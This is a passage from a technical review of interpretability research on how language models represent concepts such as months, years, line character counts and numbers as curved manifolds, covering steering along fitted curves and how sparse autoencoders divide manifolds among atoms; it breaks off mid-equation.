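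With an exponential and twelve months, the plane of the circle holds at most 63% of the variance between the months. If months occurred near each other only as often as they would by chance, all the eigenvalues would be equal. The months would then be twelve perpendicular directions in no particular order, and any plane through them would hold 18% of the variance. The same formula therefore covers both the circle and the separate directions, and the statistics of the text determine where a concept lies between the two.

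### Years have two ends

Years don't wrap round, so their matrix isn't circulant. Its values are still constant along each diagonal, but the first and last years have neighbours on only one side. Karkada and colleagues solve this case for an exponential. With the years spread evenly from $x = -1$ to $x = 1$, an eigenvector becomes a function $\varphi$ that satisfies

$$\int_{-1}^{1} e^{-|x-y|/\sigma}\, \varphi(y)\, dy = \lambda\, \varphi(x).$$

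Differentiating twice removes the integral and leaves

$$\varphi'' = -k^2 \varphi, \qquad k^2 = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\left(\frac{2\sigma}{\lambda} - 1\right).$$

The solutions are again sines and cosines, although subtracting the mean shifts the cosines by a constant. The two ends determine which frequencies are possible, and the waves no longer have to complete a whole number of cycles. The sines must satisfy $\tan k = -\sigma k$, and the cosines must satisfy a similar condition. If $\sigma$ is half the length of the range, the first component goes through about 0.65 of a cycle and the second through about 1.05. Plotting them against each other gives an arch whose ends curl slightly inwards. The faster waves add the ripples that researchers had noticed in such curves.

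This also explains why linear probes can read dates and map coordinates from language models, an older finding that had seemed to favour straight lines. A weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, and adding more waves improves the approximation. Karkada and colleagues prove, for a range that wraps round, that the squared error of the best probe falls at least as fast as $1/r$ for a one-dimensional concept and $1/\sqrt{r}$ for a map, where $r$ is the number of components the probe uses. So a probe that reads the year accurately doesn't show that the years lie along one direction.

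### How well the predictions fit

Karkada and colleagues estimated $\sigma$ from word counts, so they did not fit the predicted curves to the embeddings. They compared the predictions with embeddings they trained on 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia and with activations in Gemma 2 2B. In both, the months formed a loop and the years an open curve. In the Wikipedia embeddings, plots of one component against another closely followed the predicted waves. The components' frequencies and relative sizes matched the predictions, but their absolute sizes usually did not, because the simple version of the theory assumes that $M$ has no negative eigenvalues, while the real matrix has about as many negative as positive ones. Most of this evidence is plots, with no single number for the quality of the fit.

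The exceptions have plausible explanations. "May" is out of place in the word embeddings because it is also a verb, and Karkada and colleagues left it out when they computed the components. In Gemma, "May" is also out of place when the month is the whole prompt, but the distortion fades over the layers when the month follows "The month of the year is". The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia discusses the wars so much that those years break the symmetry. Modell and colleagues' finding that recent decades are much longer on GPT-2's curve is harder to reconcile with the theory. If only the gap between two years matters, every decade should be the same length.

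In the most informative test, Karkada and colleagues removed the statistics that the derivation uses. They set every month-to-month entry of $M$ to zero, as if months occurred together only by chance, and computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for the whole vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" occurs more often near "August". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

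They explain this with a model in which the time of year is a hidden variable that makes each word more or less likely. The important eigenvalues grow with the number of seasonal words, so changing 144 entries barely affects them. In this model, the circle is a coordinate that much of the vocabulary shares, and the months are its clearest markers.

An extension of this model gives a reason for features to combine by addition, which most of the debate assumes. In the extension, words also have yes-or-no attributes, such as being royal or plural, and season and attributes multiply the chance of two words occurring together by separate factors. $M$ is approximately the logarithm of the ratio between that chance and the chance expected if the words occurred independently, so the factors become terms in a sum. A word's vector is then a point on the seasonal loop plus a contribution along one direction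 for each attribute, all in perpendicular subspaces. The model therefore represents season as a curve and yes-or-no attributes as directions.

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the derivation to other symmetries. If the statistics of a set of words stay the same under some group of transformations, that group determines the functions that make up the embeddings. For shifts around the calendar, the functions are sines and cosines. For rotations of a sphere, they are spherical harmonics, the sphere's equivalent of sines and cosines. This accounts for a spherical map of stars and other celestial objects that researchers had found in language models.

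A transformer does much more than count pairs of words, so the theory's success with Gemma needs an explanation. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) provides part of one. Averages over the training text can describe much of how a token's average activation changes from layer to layer and how the model develops early in training. Prieto and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer only to list which words had appeared so far in a text, and it also arranged the months in a circle. *Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization* (2026) instead looks for the symmetry in a model's predictions. If the answer to "Today is Monday. Tomorrow is" moves forward one day whenever the day in the prompt does, the table of predicted probabilities is itself roughly circulant.

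This evidence strongly suggests that the shapes follow predictably from text statistics. It is strongest for word embeddings, where Karkada and colleagues changed the statistics and recomputed the result, and weaker for large language models, where it rests mainly on resemblance.

The derivation by Karkada and colleagues does not settle what the smallest unit is. Bhalla and colleagues argue that it gives meaning to the distance between two activations, which the linear representation hypothesis leaves out because it focuses on directions. Like the order of the weekdays, this is evidence against unrelated directions but not against related ones, because the derivation fixes only the dot products between the months. Peng and colleagues also found curved shapes when they plotted only the activity of a few SAE atoms, ignoring the atoms' directions, so correlated activity alone can produce a manifold.

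### Graphs that exist only in the prompt

The statistics can also come from the prompt. Park, Lee and colleagues (ICLR 2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a long random walk through the words, in which each word neighbours the previous one on the grid, without describing the grid. After enough steps, the average activations of the 16 words formed a recognisable grid in the first two principal components. The same happened with rings and hexagonal lattices.

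Park and colleagues measured the change with the *Dirichlet energy*, the sum of squared distances between the activations of neighbouring words:

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij} \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy fell as the walk got longer, and reached its minimum shortly before the model became good at predicting valid next words. If activations minimise this energy without collapsing to a point or a line, their first principal components are provably the smoothest possible waves on the graph. The model's actual components had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with these waves for the grid and 0.75 for the hexagonal lattice. For a ring, the matrix $A$ is circulant, so the waves are the same sines and cosines as for the months.

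When the words were weekdays in a shuffled order, the usual weekday order remained in the first two components, and a ring for the new order appeared in the third and fourth. Even so, the model's predictions came to follow the new order.

Park and colleagues suggested that the model reorganises its activations to solve the task. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, published in ICLR Blogposts, gives a simpler explanation. Some attention heads, the separate units of an attention step, copy the previous token's information into the current one. Others, called induction heads, look up what followed the current word earlier in the text. In a random walk, any word that followed the current word before is a valid next step, so the model can solve the task without a map.

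Switching off the 32 strongest induction heads cut the probability of a valid next word from about 0.90 to 0.40 but left the grid intact. Switching off the 32 strongest previous-token heads cut that probability to about 0.30 and disrupted the grid. Copying alone can create the grid. When the researchers gave each word a random vector and added the average of its neighbours' vectors, PCA showed a clear grid after one step.

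If the words form a ring and their random vectors have length one and are nearly perpendicular, each mixed vector has a dot product of about 1.5 with itself, 1 with its neighbours, 0.25 with the vectors two steps away and 0 with the rest. These dot products form a circulant matrix, so PCA places the words on a circle. The copying explanation is still incomplete, because previous-token heads work from the start of the text, while the grid appears only after many steps.

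Even a by-product could be useful to the model. When Park and colleagues shifted the last word's first two components to another word's position on the ring, the model's top prediction was a neighbour of that other word 61% of the time, compared with 20% without the change. The components therefore have some effect on the predicted next step, but this doesn't show that the model can use the map for anything else.

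*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B. The models reliably predicted valid next words when continuing the walk directly. They struggled when the walk was in the user's message and they had to answer in a separate reply, although the grid in their activations was just as clear. In a harder task, the models saw a walk followed by about ten examples of a rule, such as "go two steps down the grid", and had to apply the rule to a new word. Even on the four-by-four grid, they were right only about 40% of the time. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, some models got more than 75% right, so learning the rule was not the main obstacle.

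## How models compute with curves, and how behaviour follows them, 2025–2026

The grids that form during a random walk show that a clear shape in a model's activations may have little effect on the model's output. To find out whether a shape matters, researchers have to trace how later layers use it, or change it and see what happens to the output. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) did both for the ability of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to predict where a line of text ends.

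### Counting the characters in a line

Old emails, source code and court rulings often break their lines at a fixed width. To predict a break, a model needs three quantities: the number of characters already on the line, the line width and the length of the next word. Its input contains none of them, only token numbers with no lengths attached. In the study's main example, lines have at most 50 characters and the current one has 42. The next word, "aluminum", takes ten characters with its space and full stop, so it doesn't fit and the model should predict a line break.

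Gurnee and colleagues wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. Haiku adapted to every width, predicting most line breaks correctly by the third line. A linear probe read the character count almost perfectly from an early layer ($R^2$ = 0.985), but as with the years, the counts didn't lie along a line. When the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a curve that twists through six dimensions, which captured 95% of the variance between the averages.

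Two interventions showed that the model uses this curve. Deleting the curve's leading dimensions in an early layer made predictions much worse where the next token was a line break, but not elsewhere. In the "aluminum" example, the researchers subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for a different one. This changed whether the model predicted a line break, even when they altered only the six dimensions.

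The curve appears only when the outputs of several attention heads add up. The output of each important head in the first layer lies almost along a ray. In effect, each head roughly estimates the character count by multiplying the number of tokens since the last line break by an average token length of about four characters, with a correction for unusually long or short tokens. The heads specialise in different stretches of the line. Five of them together predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97.

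The researchers also used their knowledge of the mechanism to disrupt it. Some of the heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in files that list changes to code. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" text drew these heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings tested had only a moderate effect. The few with a severe effect came mostly from code, and strings that diverted more attention tended to disrupt the prediction more.

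### How attention compares two curves

An attention head gives every earlier token a score and copies most from the tokens with the highest scores. To compute a score, it multiplies the current activation by one matrix and the earlier token's activation by another, and takes the dot product of the results. The activations at line-break tokens lie on a second curve, which represents the width of the line that each token ends. A head can therefore compare the count with the width by lining up the two curves.

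A simple circle shows why this takes more than one dimension. Suppose that a count of $i$ lies at the angle $\theta i$ and a width of $k$ at the angle $\theta k$, and that the head's matrices turn the count forward by $\epsilon$ characters. The score is then

$$\cos(\theta(k - i - \epsilon)),$$

which is highest when exactly $\epsilon$ characters remain, whatever the width. If the count and the width were each a single number, the score would be a multiple of $i \times k$. A count of 45 in a 50-character line would score 2,250, and a count of 60 in an 80-character line would score 4,800, although the first line is nearly full and the second has room for 20 more characters.

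Gurnee and colleagues found *boundary heads* that work this way on the real curves. Each aligns a character count with a slightly larger line width, so it attends to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. One head isn't precise enough. In a set of three, the first gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the other two have different offsets, and the sum of all three distinguishes the two cases. This sum forms a new curve for the number of characters remaining, with 92% of its variance in two dimensions.

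A single circle would be too coarse for 150 counts, because neighbouring counts would almost coincide. With more dimensions, the curve can ripple, which keeps neighbours apart without making the activations very long. The ripples have a side effect called ringing: as two counts move apart, their similarity falls below zero and then rises again. Two waves with equal weights are enough to produce it. The similarity

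$$\frac{\cos x + \cos 2x}{2}$$

starts at 1, falls to −0.56 and climbs back to 0 on the opposite side of the loop. These are the same kind of waves that Karkada and colleagues derived from word counts. They also have a property that an arbitrary curve with as many bends would lack, which is that a single linear map can slide every point along the curve by the same amount. The boundary heads depend on this.

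Near the end of the model, the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word occupy perpendicular subspaces. The word fits if its length is no greater than the number of characters left, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. A boundary fitted to the average activations predicted line breaks in real data with an AUC of 0.91. Some of the error came from Haiku's guesses about the next word.

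### Ten atoms or one curve

The same computation can also be described in terms of atoms. Gurnee and colleagues took these from a dictionary of 10 million atoms that they had trained for Haiku. The dictionary is a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once. Ten of its atoms track the character count. For example, one is active between about 35 and 55 characters and another between 45 and 65. The ranges widen as the count rises, and two or three atoms are active at a time. The ten atoms together reconstruct the curve closely, with slight kinks near each atom's direction. In this description, a boundary head is a table of interactions between count atoms and width atoms.

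The two descriptions contain nearly the same information, but the geometric one is much shorter. Describing the computation with atoms turns one simple rule, "move the count forward a little and compare", into a long list of interactions between pieces, which Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax". The geometric description takes a lot of researchers' time, however, and they have to know which variable they are looking for.

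They had first tried to do the analysis without atoms, and made little progress. They trained probes for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, and they did not expect the line width to be represented only at line breaks. They found the right variables by studying the atoms. Dozens of atoms seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and reading the passages that activated each one was not enough to tell them apart. The differences became clear only on the artificially wrapped text. For the parts of the computation that involve meaning, such as predicting "aluminum", they could use only the atoms.

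The counting atoms are also more stable than the splitting experiments would suggest. Dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve into very similar ranges, and larger ones did not keep making the ranges finer. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the start of the line anchors the division. However, there was some splitting by line width, with three atoms covering the same range of counts but responding differently to the width.

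Line-breaking is common in training data, and the researchers chose it partly because the model does it well, so the mechanism behind it may be unusually tidy. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, which repeats the set-up on open models, reports that size alone does not determine how well a model predicts line breaks.

### Adding on several circles at once

Models may also use a curve to add. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested their helix in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They ran the model on problems such as $a' + b$ and replaced the activation at $a'$ with the helix's prediction for a different number $a$. If the helix captures what the model uses, the answer should shift towards $a + b$. At the best layer, the replacement raised the raw score of $a + b$ by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for copying the entire activation and 6.13 for the best principal components. A helix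 fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect.

The helix is probably not the whole representation. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that principal components did better than the helix in three of five other tasks, including integer division and multiplying by 1.5.

They propose that the model adds by the "Clock" algorithm, which works like turning the hand of a clock. On a dial with ten positions, 18 sits at 8, and adding 4 moves it to 2. Dials with other periods narrow down the answer further. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last token, layers 14 to 18 build a helix for $a + b$, and later layers turn it into an answer. The missing piece is how the model combines the two helices. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that it uses identities such as

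$$\cos(a + b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b,$$

but they could not isolate this step.

Feucht and colleagues looked for where Llama 3.1 8B does addition. Goodfire's summary of their study, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, opens with the question of which month comes six months after August. As with weekdays, the model adds ordinary numbers (6 + 8 = 14) and then converts the sum to a month (February). To find these steps, the researchers searched each layer for a small subspace with a specific causal role. For example, copying the "input month" subspace from one prompt to another should make the model answer as if the month had changed. This worked more than 95% of the time just before the multilayer perceptron in layer 18, but about 80 percentage points less often just after it, where the sum appeared instead.

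When the researchers copied the relevant subspace from a month question into an unrelated addition problem, the model answered with the predicted number, such as 14, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases. It never answered with a month. Even for month questions that the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the copied subspace produced the correct sum in 63% of cases. On these questions, the model could often add but failed to convert the sum to a month.

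Just 28 of the neurons in layer 18, about 0.2%, perform most of the addition. Switching them off reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the layer's other neurons reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes its part of the sum onto a circle with the same period. Each neuron multiplies two readings of its input. In about 17 of them, at least on questions about dates and times, one reading depends on the month and the other on the number of months to add. The trigonometric identity also requires products of this kind.

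The circle of months therefore plays a smaller part in the addition than expected. At the last token, where the addition takes place, a circle for the answer appears only in layers 22 to 25, after the model has computed the sum. The addition itself uses circles for numbers, which plotting the months would not have revealed. It is unclear whether other models add this way, or how Llama turns a sum of 14 into February.

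### Steering along a fitted curve

Each of these studies explains one mechanism. Wurgaft and colleagues tested the more general claim that the shape of a concept in activation space determines how a model's behaviour changes when someone steers it. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions whose answers are weekdays, months, letters or ages.

They fitted each curve to activations at the last token in layer 28, close to the output. They first reduced the activations to 64 principal components, then averaged the activations with the same correct answer, so "two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" both counted towards Wednesday. Finally, they drew a spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, exactly through these averages. Weekdays and months gave closed loops, and letters and ages gave curves with two ends.

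Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the averages for the starting and final answers, and $u_0$ and $u_1$ their positions along the curve. The function $s$ turns a position into an activation. As $t$ goes from 0 to 1, the two ways of steering are

$$h(t) = (1 - t)\,h_0 + t\,h_1 \quad \text{(straight)}, \qquad h(t) = s\big((1 - t)\,u_0 + t\,u_1\big) \quad \text{(along the curve)}.$$

The researchers also needed a geometry for behaviour. They recorded the probability of each possible answer, plus one entry for everything else, and averaged these lists for each correct answer. Taking the square root of every probability puts the lists on a sphere, where they fitted a second curve. For weekdays, it is also a loop, because the model gives some of its remaining probability to neighbouring days. The distance between two sets of probabilities $p$ and $q$ is

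$$-\log \sum_i \sqrt{p_i q_i},$$

which is zero if they are identical. If a steered model were split evenly between Monday and Thursday, and the closest normal output gave Monday 90% and Thursday nothing, the distance would be 0.40. Adding up the distance to the nearest point on the behaviour curve over 50 steps gives a total deviation for a path.

In the table, "distance match" is the correlation between distances in activation space and distances along the behaviour curve.

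| Task | Distance match, along the curve | Distance match, straight | Deviation, along the curve | Deviation, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |
| 5 × 5 grid of words | 0.99 | 0.90 | – | – |
| 9 × 9 cylinder of words | 0.99 | 0.81 | – | – |
| Position of a car in video | 0.99 | 0.06 | – | – |

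On average, steering along the curve reduced the deviation by a factor of 2.8. Straight paths caused jumps in the other tasks, as they had for weekdays. Near the middle of these paths, unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any of the answers.

The model learned the grid and the cylinder from the prompt, which contained random walks like those of Park and colleagues. For these, the researchers fitted a surface with two coordinates. Changing one coordinate moved the prediction horizontally across the grid without changing its vertical position, and changing the other moved it vertically without changing its horizontal position.

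The video task used a small network trained to predict the next frame of Mountain Car, a game in which a car must build momentum to get out of a valley. Moving the network's activations along the curve made the car travel smoothly up the hill. Moving them in a straight line made the car blur and then jump to its destination. The curve almost closes on itself because the network gives similar activations to the far left wall and the goal, so the straight-line distance between two activations barely indicates how far apart the car's positions are.

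Wurgaft and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, choosing a path along the behaviour curve and searching for activations that would produce it. They started the search from a straight line, and the resulting paths bent towards the activation curve. The $R^2$ of their fit to this curve was 0.75 to 0.78 for weekdays, months and letters and 0.47 for ages, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for straight lines.

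Wurgaft and colleagues find the match between activations and behaviour striking because nothing guarantees it. But some of the high correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. For letters and ages, the researchers supplied the order of the points. Even if the averages for the 91 ages were random, joining them in numerical order would make distances along the curve roughly proportional to the difference in age in both spaces, so the distances would still correlate. The same caution applies to the grid and the cylinder. In the video task, the researchers computed the probabilities of the car's positions from the activations, so the video frames are better evidence than the correlation.

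The comparison between steering methods isn't quite fair either. Straight steering replaced the entire activation with an average, while steering along the curve changed only the 64 principal components and kept the rest of the prompt's activation. Some of straight steering's extra deviation may therefore come from losing the rest of the activation. A straight path within the same 64 components would have been a cleaner baseline.

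The method also depends on knowing the answers and their order in advance. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, developed a version that needs neither labelled averages nor a prescribed loop or line. It reliably reached the target answer on all four arithmetic tasks, but its paths were more natural than the baselines' only where there were few possible answers. Wurgaft and colleagues have not tested concepts such as refusal or flattery, which are not themselves the next token. Straight steering can work for less tidy concepts, though with side effects. In *Stories in Space* (2026), it changed a model's beliefs about a story's emotion or genre, but steering towards sadness often increased anger too.

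### A curve of beliefs about numbers

Weekdays are separate values, so it is hard to say what should happen between them. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) used a task with a correct answer at every point. They gave Llama 3.2 1B a list of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution. When the researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the activations formed a smooth curve.

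The experiment compared two ways to steer the model from a mean of 300 to one of 500. The first moved its final-layer activations halfway along the straight line towards those for 700. The mean of the model's predictions reached 500, but their spread became much too large. The second moved the activations along a spline through the average activations, which changed the mean and kept the spread close to 100.

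However, a large spread can be natural. When the numbers in the prompt suddenly switched from a mean of 300 to one of 700, the model's predictions quickly moved to the new mean but became much more spread out, and took about 300 tokens to settle. Greater uncertainty makes sense after an abrupt change in the data. An activation that lies off the curve for a fixed spread can therefore be normal in other circumstances.

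Sarfati and colleagues also varied the spread on its own, which gave a second curve. They could not reconstruct the surface formed by all combinations of mean and spread by adding points from the two curves. In an additive mixture of manifolds, mean and spread would therefore have to form a single two-dimensional unit, even though people think of them as separate quantities.

### Is the curve a single unit?

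The steering results show that steering to points on a straight line between two distant values often works badly, but not that the model treats the curve as one object. Suppose each day of the week had its own direction, perpendicular to the others. The midpoint between Monday and Thursday would then contain half of each and nothing of Tuesday or Wednesday, so the model's answer should jump from Monday to Thursday. The fitted curve passes exactly through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday, so the model should name them in order. Seven separate directions would therefore predict both main results for days of the week.

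A flat circle predicts the jump less well. On a circle of radius 1, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday is 0.22 from the centre, in the direction halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday, so a model that used only the angle would still pass through the days in order on the straight path. The jumps suggest that the model also uses dimensions outside the plane, or that the strength of the representation matters.

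The reverse search is ambiguous in the same way. If the target behaviour passes through Tuesday, the search must find activations that make the model answer "Tuesday". Those activations could resemble the usual ones for Tuesday whether the days form a continuous curve or a set of separate directions in a familiar order.

Coordinated changes to several atoms can also follow a curve. Bhalla and colleagues point out that an SAE can capture a manifold with a small group of atoms whose span contains all of it. Moving along the curve then means adjusting those atoms together. Sarfati and colleagues came close to demonstrating this. They trained a linear probe for each of nine means from 300 to 700, then steered with a weighted sum of the probes' directions, changing the weights along the way. Between 300 and 500, this kept the spread nearly constant, whereas steering along a single probe direction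 did not. The evidence counts against steering with one fixed direction, including that of a single atom that covers only one stretch of a curve, a problem that later work on tiling examines.

Computations that treat all of a curve's values alike are better evidence that the curve is a single unit. In the boundary heads, the interactions between count atoms and width atoms depend mostly on the difference between count and width, and one shift along the curve accounts for nearly all of the pattern. The list of atoms can describe this regularity once someone has found it, but gives no reason to expect it, since the interactions could have followed any pattern. After finding one boundary head, Gurnee and colleagues correctly predicted from the geometry that there would be others, because a single head could not produce the curvature they saw in the output.

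Another test is to leave out some values when fitting the curve. If the values are unrelated directions, the curve should miss those left out, whereas a real continuous feature should allow interpolation. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that numbers left out of the fit still lay on the helix. Sarfati and colleagues could estimate the probe for a mean of 350 from the probes for other means. For weekdays, one could fit the curve without Wednesday and check whether the model still answers "Wednesday" when steered along the curve from Tuesday to Thursday. Wurgaft and colleagues included all seven days in their fit, so their experiment did not test this.

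## How a sparse autoencoder covers a manifold, 2025–2026

An SAE has to rebuild a concept from straight directions, even if the concept lies on a curve. The number of atoms that can be active at once largely determines how the SAE divides the curve among its atoms. One can work out this division by hand for a flat circle of radius 1.

### Covering a circle

Start with an SAE that can use only one atom at a time, and give it $n$ atoms spaced evenly around the circle. The best reconstruction of a point uses the nearest atom, at whatever strength comes closest. If the angle between the point and the atom is $\theta$, the squared error is $\sin^2\theta$. Averaging this over the arc nearest to each atom gives

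$$\frac{n}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi/n}^{\pi/n}\sin^2\theta\,d\theta = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{n}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{n}.$$

The error is about 0.18 with four atoms, 0.05 with eight and 0.013 with sixteen. Doubling the number of atoms cuts the error to roughly a quarter, but never to zero. Each atom is active on its own stretch of the circle, an arrangement called *tiling*.

When two atoms $a$ and $b$ are active at once, they can produce only the points $z_1 a + z_2 b$ with $z_1, z_2 \geq 0$, because their strengths can't be negative. These points fill the wedge between the two directions, which is a quarter of the plane if $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular. Reaching a point outside the wedge would require subtracting at least one of them. Three atoms spaced 120 degrees apart cover the whole plane. They divide it into three wedges, and the two atoms bordering each wedge can rebuild any point in it exactly.

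Four atoms that point right, up, left and down also work, and they suit an ordinary SAE better. The right atom's strength is the horizontal coordinate passed through a ReLU, and the left atom's is the negative of that coordinate passed through a ReLU. With three atoms, each has to be active over 240 degrees of the circle, but a ReLU without an offset is active over only 180.

So four atoms are enough for perfect accuracy. An SAE with an L1 penalty still gains a little from more atoms, because a point close to an atom needs less total strength. If the two nearest of $n$ atoms rebuild each point exactly, the average total strength is $\frac{n}{\pi}\tan\frac{\pi}{n}$.

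| Atoms on the circle | Squared error, one active | Total strength, two active |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.18 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| 16 | 0.013 | 1.01 |

The total strength can't fall below 1, because atoms of length 1 can't add up to a vector of length 1 with a smaller total. The gain from each extra atom therefore shrinks quickly, but it never reaches zero.

### Competition for atoms

In a real dictionary, an atom that covers one more stretch of a circle is not available for anything else. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, by Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, treats SAE training as a problem of dividing $N$ atoms among features. If feature $i$ is present in a fraction $p_i$ of activations, and has a loss of $L_i(n_i)$ when it gets $n_i$ atoms, the best division minimises

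$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N.$$

This requires each atom to be used for only one feature, but absorption violates that condition. It also requires the features to occupy perpendicular subspaces, which superposition prevents. Both conditions are simplifying assumptions in the paper.

A yes-or-no feature with a single direction has a loss of 1 without an atom and a loss of $\lambda$, the sparsity penalty, with one. More atoms don't reduce the loss further. If all features were like this, an SAE with $N$ atoms would give one to each of the $N$ most common features, and a larger dictionary would cover rarer ones too.

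A manifold can take up atoms that would otherwise go to rare features, because its loss can keep falling as atoms are added. Suppose a manifold is present in 1% of activations, and one more atom would lower its loss by 0.001 each time. Averaged over all activations, that atom would save 0.00001. Using it for a yes-or-no feature that occurs once in 200,000 activations would save at most 0.000005, so the atom goes to the manifold and the rare feature is left out of the dictionary.

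To see how far this can go, Michaud and colleagues assumed that the $i$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that every feature's loss falls as $n^{-\beta}$. At the best division, the last atom given to each feature saves the same amount, which leads to

$$n_i \propto i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}.$$

If $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$, manifolds saturate quickly, and the number of features in the dictionary grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is less than $\alpha$, the most common features take a fixed share of all atoms however large the dictionary gets, and the number of features grows only as $N^{1/\gamma}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary ten times as large contains about five times as many features.

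A single manifold can cause this. In a simulation where the most common feature was a manifold with a slowly falling loss and all the others were yes-or-no features, an SAE with 100 million atoms found only 3 million features. Nearly all the other atoms went to the manifold.

Whether real SAEs behave like this depends on the shape of real manifolds. Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on one artificial shape at a time. With a fixed radius, a circle could use dozens of atoms before the loss levelled off, and hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions could use at least 10,000, with a $\beta$ of about 0.05. When the distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, as it does when a feature varies in strength, the loss levelled off after about two atoms per dimension, which for a circle is the four-atom solution above.

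The encoder is probably the reason. An atom that is active only on a narrow arc needs a negative offset. With an offset of −0.9, it is active on points of length 1 that lie within 26 degrees of its direction. For points of length 2, the limit is 63 degrees, and points of length 0.5 never activate it. A narrow tile therefore works only for points of one length, while the four-atom solution needs no offsets and works for points of any length.

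Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows what would happen without this limit by analysing the L1 objective with the best possible non-negative code in place of the encoder's output. If two atoms with different directions rebuild a point, a single atom in the point's direction could do so with less total strength. With unlimited atoms, the best dictionary therefore has one atom for every ray of data from the SAE's constant offset. On points arranged in a cross, an SAE with 30 atoms used only four, one for each arm. Splitting stops once every point's error is within a threshold set by the sparsity penalty.

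By this argument, the atoms for seven weekdays that vary only in strength would stop splitting once there were seven, while those for a continuous circle would keep splitting as the dictionary grew. But activations in a language model combine many concepts, so nearly every one lies on its own ray, and a large enough dictionary would have one atom per activation. Gao and colleagues had warned that such a dictionary would be useless. Practical dictionaries are much too small to reach this limit, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's character-count atoms did not become steadily narrower in larger dictionaries.

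Michaud and colleagues did not settle which case applies to real SAEs. They looked for atoms with nearly identical directions, which heavy tiling should produce. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, only 10 to 100 atoms overlapped with their nearest neighbour by more than 0.97, and in the one SAE they examined closely, those neighbours were dead. An SAE for the vision model Inception-v1 had many more close pairs, but these may be duplicates. Neighbouring atoms around a flat circle reach an overlap of 0.97 only when there are at least about 26, so the Gemma result is evidence against extreme tiling but provides little evidence about circles with eight or ten atoms.

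Their estimates of $\alpha$ don't settle the question either. They measured slopes of −0.57 and −0.74 from how often Gemma Scope atoms are active, and suggested an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their formula the slope is $-(1+\alpha)$, so these measurements would make $\alpha$ negative and tiling harmless. They consider the plateau for features of varying strength the best argument that manifolds do little damage, but they are unsure whether it holds for curves that ripple through many dimensions.

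### Capture, shattering and dilution

The allocation model counts a manifold's atoms without describing what each one does. Bhalla and colleagues took up that question in April 2026. Their starting point is the additive mixture of manifolds. Written with coordinates, it is

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} \gamma_i(\theta_i)\,V_i + \epsilon.$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the position on manifold $i$ (an angle, for a circle), $\gamma_i$ turns it into a point in a flat space of $k_i$ dimensions, $V_i$ places that space inside the activation space, and $\epsilon$ is noise. Older methods for finding manifolds assume that each data point belongs to only one manifold, so they can group the points. In an additive mixture, a point belongs to several manifolds at once, so researchers have to group the atoms instead.

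An SAE *captures* a manifold $\mathcal{M}$ if one small, fixed group of atoms $G$ is enough to rebuild every point on it. With positions measured from the manifold's own centre, the condition is

$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_{i \in G} z_i(x)\,d_i \Big\rVert \leq \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } \mathcal{M},$$

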